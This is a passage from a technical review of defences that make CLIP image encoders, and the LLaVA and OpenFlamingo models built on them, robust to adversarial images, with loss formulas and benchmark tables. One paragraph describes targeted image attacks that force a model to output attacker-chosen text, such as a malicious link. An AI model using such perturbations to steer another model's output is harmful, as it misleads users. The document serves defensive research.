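### Why a non-robust teacher can work

Fu and colleagues cite a student with 0% robust accuracy as evidence for the first premise, but that student learned only from clean images. Non-robust teachers produced fairly robust students when the students trained on attacked images instead. For example, one such student, a ResNet-18 in Zi and colleagues' comparison of soft labels, reached 42.87% accuracy under AutoAttack.

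Fu and colleagues' own experiments show the same contrast. When they distilled the ordinary ViT-B/16 into a ViT-B/32 using only clean images, the student's accuracy under PGD-10 was 11.72%, lower than the 17.38% of a CLIP with no further training. With the same teacher, training on attacked images with the transfer loss gave an accuracy of 38.06%.

As in ARD, the teacher only has to be right about the clean image. The student becomes robust by learning to match the teacher's output while under repeated attack.

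CLIP therefore does not need a special form of robustness to be a useful teacher. Proxy robustness matters only if the target is the teacher's prediction on the attacked image, as in HPT-GPD's second stage. Naghavian and Tavassolipour's method and the prediction matching in the TRAG paper take their main target from the clean image, and both produced robust students. Fu and colleagues could have tested whether proxy robustness helps by using the warm-up loss in the second stage as well, but their ablation does not include this test.

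An ordinary teacher still makes a difference. Three of the papers compare training on attacked images with and without one:

| Method | Clean, without teacher | Clean, with teacher | Robust, without teacher | Robust, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT, teacher term only | 46.99% | 58.28% | 26.96% | 28.44% |
| Confidence-aware weighting | 45.58% | 51.50% | 30.39% | 33.64% |
| Adversarial Prompt Distillation | 70.98% | 75.73% | 43.78% | 48.38% |

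Clean accuracy improves more than robustness in every row, though only slightly more in the last. Some of the improvement in robustness may come from the higher clean accuracy, because a model that misclassifies an unmodified image will rarely classify the attacked version correctly.

These methods don't need a robust teacher, but they all attack the student throughout training, so each is still a form of adversarial fine-tuning with an added teacher.

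### Would a robust CLIP be a better teacher?

Fu and colleagues found that a robust CLIP was a worse teacher than an ordinary one on most datasets, although robust soft labels had given CIFAR-10 students 8.6 points more than ordinary labels. They fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 adversarially on TinyImageNet before using it as the teacher, with the transfer loss alone. The student's accuracy under attack rose from 31.30% to 51.88% on TinyImageNet but fell by between 4 and 27 points on all nine other datasets they report. They conclude that adversarially fine-tuning the teacher first is inappropriate.

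The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the teacher was already specialised in TinyImageNet, the small dataset on which both it and the student were trained. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, a larger teacher fine-tuned on all of ImageNet did much better. Even with a standard untargeted attack during training, its student was 1.8 points more robust than FARE, which uses an ordinary teacher.

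The training losses differ as well, so this is only a rough measure of what a robust teacher adds. Neither experiment tests a teacher like ΔCLIP, which became robust through training on web-scale data and has not specialised in one small set of classes. A more direct comparison would distil the same student from ΔCLIP and from an ordinary CLIP of similar size, using the same loss and attack.

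## Reusing one robust image encoder in models that generate text

Some larger models also use CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, passes each picture through a CLIP ViT-L/14 and sends the output to Vicuna, a language model with seven billion parameters. OpenFlamingo, another open model, combines the same encoder with a different language model. A developer who makes this encoder robust once can use it in both models without distilling it into students.

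### Replacing the encoder

LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder to turn an image into a sequence of vectors. A small network called the projection layer converts these into the same format as the language model's word vectors, and the language model reads them together with the user's question. LLaVA's developers froze the encoder and trained the projection layer and the language model, so both adapted to the exact vectors that CLIP produces.

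To replace the encoder, a developer loads new weights into it and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This works only if the new encoder gives clean images nearly the same vectors as the old one. Suppose each vector had two numbers, (0.9, 0.1) for a dog and (0.1, 0.9) for a car. If a new image encoder and its text encoder both swapped the two numbers, CLIP would classify images as well as before, because the cosine similarities would not change. But LLaVA would describe dogs as cars, because the rest of its model would still interpret the vectors in the old order.

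FARE suits this use because it keeps the vectors close to CLIP's, whereas TeCoA can change their length. *Robust CLIP* compares the two in both models, with fine-tuning and attacks both at 4/255. CIDEr scores the COCO captions by how well they agree with captions written by people (higher is better). VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs.

| Model | Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
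|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | Ordinary CLIP | 79.7 | 1.1 | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenFlamingo | TeCoA | 66.9 | 21.6 | 44.8% | 21.3% |
| OpenFlamingo | FARE | 74.1 | 22.8 | 46.1% | 21.0% |
| LLaVA | Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA | TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| LLaVA | FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE loses less than half as much caption quality on clean images as TeCoA, and the two are about equally robust on VQAv2. A single fine-tuning run of the image encoder protects both text-generating models and costs around a thousand dollars by the earlier estimate.

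Distilling LLaVA's image encoder into a smaller one would save little, because the encoder, a ViT-L/14, has only about 4% of the model's parameters and accounts for a similarly small share of its computation.

### Better encoders for existing models

Two later methods also produce encoders that fit into an existing LLaVA. The developers of PMG-AFT, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add captions to FARE's loss. Their method, DAFT, fine-tunes on COCO with the loss

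$$\max\left(\cos(\phi(x'), \psi(t^-)) - \cos(\phi(x'), \psi(t^+)) + 0.2,\ 0\right) + 0.5\left\|\phi(x') - \phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

Here t⁺ is the image's own caption and t⁻ is the wrong caption in the batch that best matches the attacked image x′. If x′ has a similarity of 0.25 to t⁺ and 0.20 to t⁻, the first term is 0.15. It reaches zero once the similarity to t⁺ is at least 0.2 higher than the similarity to t⁻. The second term comes from FARE.

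An ablation at 2/255 shows how much the second term matters for replacement. The table averages two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets.

| Loss | Captions, attacked | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Caption term only | 30.1 | 24.2% |
| Closeness to CLIP only | 39.2 | 29.0% |
| Both (DAFT) | 41.5 | 30.1% |

On VQAv2 at 4/255, DAFT reached 34.5%, compared with 33.0% for a FARE encoder also trained on COCO. With 1,000 test images, a difference of 1.5 points could be due to chance, but DAFT was ahead on five of the six datasets.

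The captions add little training time. The DAFT paper lists 162 seconds per batch for DAFT, 159 for FARE, 166 for TeCoA and 171 for PMG-AFT. The unit is probably wrong, since a batch has only 64 images and two A100s at peak speed would need about half a second to process it, based on the operation count used for ΔCLIP. The times may cover many batches, but the ratios between them are still informative.

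AdPO, from Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, trains the encoder as part of a complete model that generates text. To save compute, it uses a language model with only 450 million parameters, then moves the encoder to LLaVA. For each ImageNet image, training has four steps:

1. Attack the encoder as FARE does.
2. Have the small model describe the clean image x and the attacked image x′.
3. Treat the first description, y₊, as the preferred answer and the second, y₋, as the rejected one.
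4. Update only the encoder, using a preference loss and a second loss that raises the probability of y₊ given x′.

The preference loss comes from a standard method for training language models on people's choices between answers:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\,|\,x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_-\,|\,x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\,|\,x')}\right)$$

π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the original model, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the good description of the clean image becomes more likely or the bad description of the attacked image becomes less likely. It doesn't directly reward a good description of the attacked image, so AdPO needs the second loss. That loss weights each word by the probability the model already gives it, so a word with a probability of 0.5 gets fifty times the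 weight of one with 0.01.

With an AdPO encoder trained at 2/255, LLaVA answered 73.6% of VQAv2 questions correctly on clean images and 37.6% on images attacked at 4/255. Liu and colleagues compare the 37.6% with 23.0% for a FARE encoder also trained at 2/255. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 reaches 30.5%, so AdPO's lead over the best version of FARE is about seven points.

Even this lead is uncertain. In the first version of the paper, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported only 23.1% at 4/255 for an AdPO encoder trained at 2/255, about the same as FARE. The most visible change to the method since then is the weighting of words in the second loss, and an increase of more than 14 points seems large for that change alone.

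Developers can reuse a robust CLIP encoder only in models built on the same original encoder, unless they retrain the other parts. This limits how many models can share the compute spent on training it. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, does not use CLIP. Liu and colleagues also applied AdPO to this model and report 48.5% on VQAv2 under attack, compared with 34.7% for FARE.

### Training a language model around ΔCLIP

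ΔCLIP cannot go directly into an existing LLaVA. It was trained from scratch, so its embeddings don't have the same meaning as those of OpenAI's CLIP. Its ViT-H/14 also produces vectors of 1,280 numbers, but LLaVA's projection layer takes vectors of 1,024. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a new LLaVA around ΔCLIP with the standard recipe and called it ΔLLaVA.

They then added adversarial instruction tuning. Instruction tuning teaches LLaVA to answer questions about images. In the adversarial version, PGD changes each image to make the correct answer less likely, and training makes that answer more likely again. Wang and colleagues reduced the computing resources needed by training small matrices added to the language model instead of all its weights. The table shows the results, with the tuning budget in brackets.

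| Model | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 121.7 | 4.4 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% | 94.0 | 41.1 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% | 106.8 | 52.8 |
| ΔLLaVA | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 120.1 | 100.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA (4/255) | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% | 116.6 | 104.4 |
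| Δ²LLaVA (8/255) | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% | 108.6 | 95.4 |

ΔLLaVA is almost twice as robust as LLaVA with FARE on both tasks at 4/255. Its higher clean accuracy than ordinary LLaVA on VQAv2 is misleading, because the ordinary CLIP in this table uses 224-pixel images and ΔCLIP uses 336. In a separate test with both at 336 pixels, ordinary LLaVA scored 76.6% and ΔLLaVA 75.9%, so the robust encoder lowered accuracy by less than a point.

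Adversarial tuning added 5.3 points on VQAv2 at an attack budget of 4/255. Tuning at 8/255 added 11.3 points at that budget but lowered clean accuracy by more than five points. The tuning took about 1.5 days on four machines with eight A5000 GPUs each, or 1,152 GPU-hours. That is far less than the 43,000 chip-hours used for ΔCLIP, which other developers can download.

The tuning also helps against targeted attacks, which try to make the model output text chosen by the attacker, such as a link to a malicious website. At 4/255, these attacks always succeeded against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and never against the robust models. At 16/255, they succeeded in 65.0% of attempts with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% (2 of 60) with the Δ²LLaVA tuned at 8/255.

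### Adversarial tuning with an ordinary encoder

Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial instruction tuning with an ordinary CLIP encoder and got "a completely crashed model". *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports the same failure. In its experiments, the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, while performance under a strong attack stayed at about zero.

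A likely reason is that an attack on an ordinary encoder can give a photograph of a dog nearly the same vectors as a photograph of a car. The language model then receives nearly the same input for two different correct answers. Training cannot teach it to tell the two photographs apart, so it learns to rely less on the image.

Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial tuning requires a robust encoder. Neither group tried this tuning with a FARE encoder, so the robust encoder may not need to be trained from scratch.

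Malik and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and found that training it along with the language model lowered the average caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang and colleagues trained the encoder, but at a twentieth of the normal learning rate, which may have preserved most of its robustness.

For a model that still has an ordinary encoder, Malik and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each image before the model processes it. This raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies. The noise did not protect against fully adaptive white-box attacks, so it can't replace a robust encoder.

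### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

Malik and colleagues argue that methods such as FARE achieve only modest robustness because they force the encoder's embeddings to stay close to CLIP's. They compared LLaVA models built on several encoders, including some from AdvXL, the project that preceded ΔCLIP. The table averages results over two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with 500 images each. The attack is a sequence of AutoAttack-style PGD runs at 8/255 that uses several correct answers per image.

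| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 | none | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | web pairs, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
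| AdvXL ViT-L/14 | web pairs | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial instruction tuning | web pairs | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The AdvXL ViT-L/14 beat FARE by 28.5 points on captioning and 11.7 on question answering, although both encoders are the same size and use 336-pixel images. On VQAv2, AdvXL scored 37.6% and FARE 19.1%, close to the 41.1% and 20.7% that Wang and colleagues measured for ΔLLaVA and FARE at this budget. ΔCLIP's larger encoder and higher resolution are therefore probably not the main reasons for its large lead over FARE.

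However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of staying close to CLIP. The AdvXL encoders were also trained on far more data than FARE's. The ViT-B/16 was not constrained to stay close to CLIP and was still less robust than FARE, although it is also a smaller network. The AdvXL encoders' training also used CLIP, since their pre-training matched images to the outputs of a frozen CLIP text encoder.

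The type of training data explains the results better. Malik and colleagues tested AdvXL's ViT-H/14 before and after adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. The fine-tuning lowered its COCO score under attack from 57.2 to 43.9, and its clean accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, from 42.3% to 21.0%.

To choose encoders, they trained a linear map from each encoder's vectors to CLIP's, then measured zero-shot robustness after the mapping. The AdvXL encoders did well on this test and in LLaVA. The ImageNet classifiers did poorly on the test, and the one they tried in LLaVA did poorly there too. This suggests that a good encoder needs to contain much of the same information as CLIP, but its vectors don't have to match CLIP's if the projection layer can be retrained.

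Malik and colleagues also don't make clear how they built the FARE model. They describe the whole comparison as using standard LLaVA training, but also call FARE a plug-and-play method. If they retrained the language model to work with only the other encoders, some of the gap comes from that retraining.

Staying close to CLIP could still make an encoder less robust. A FARE loss of zero would mean that the encoder is fully robust and agrees with CLIP, so the two goals don't inherently conflict. But they do conflict if CLIP's vectors depend on fine details that a small perturbation can erase, because no robust encoder could then reproduce those vectors. Training one encoder with FARE's loss and another with a contrastive loss on the same web-scale data, then retraining LLaVA with each, would show how large this effect is.
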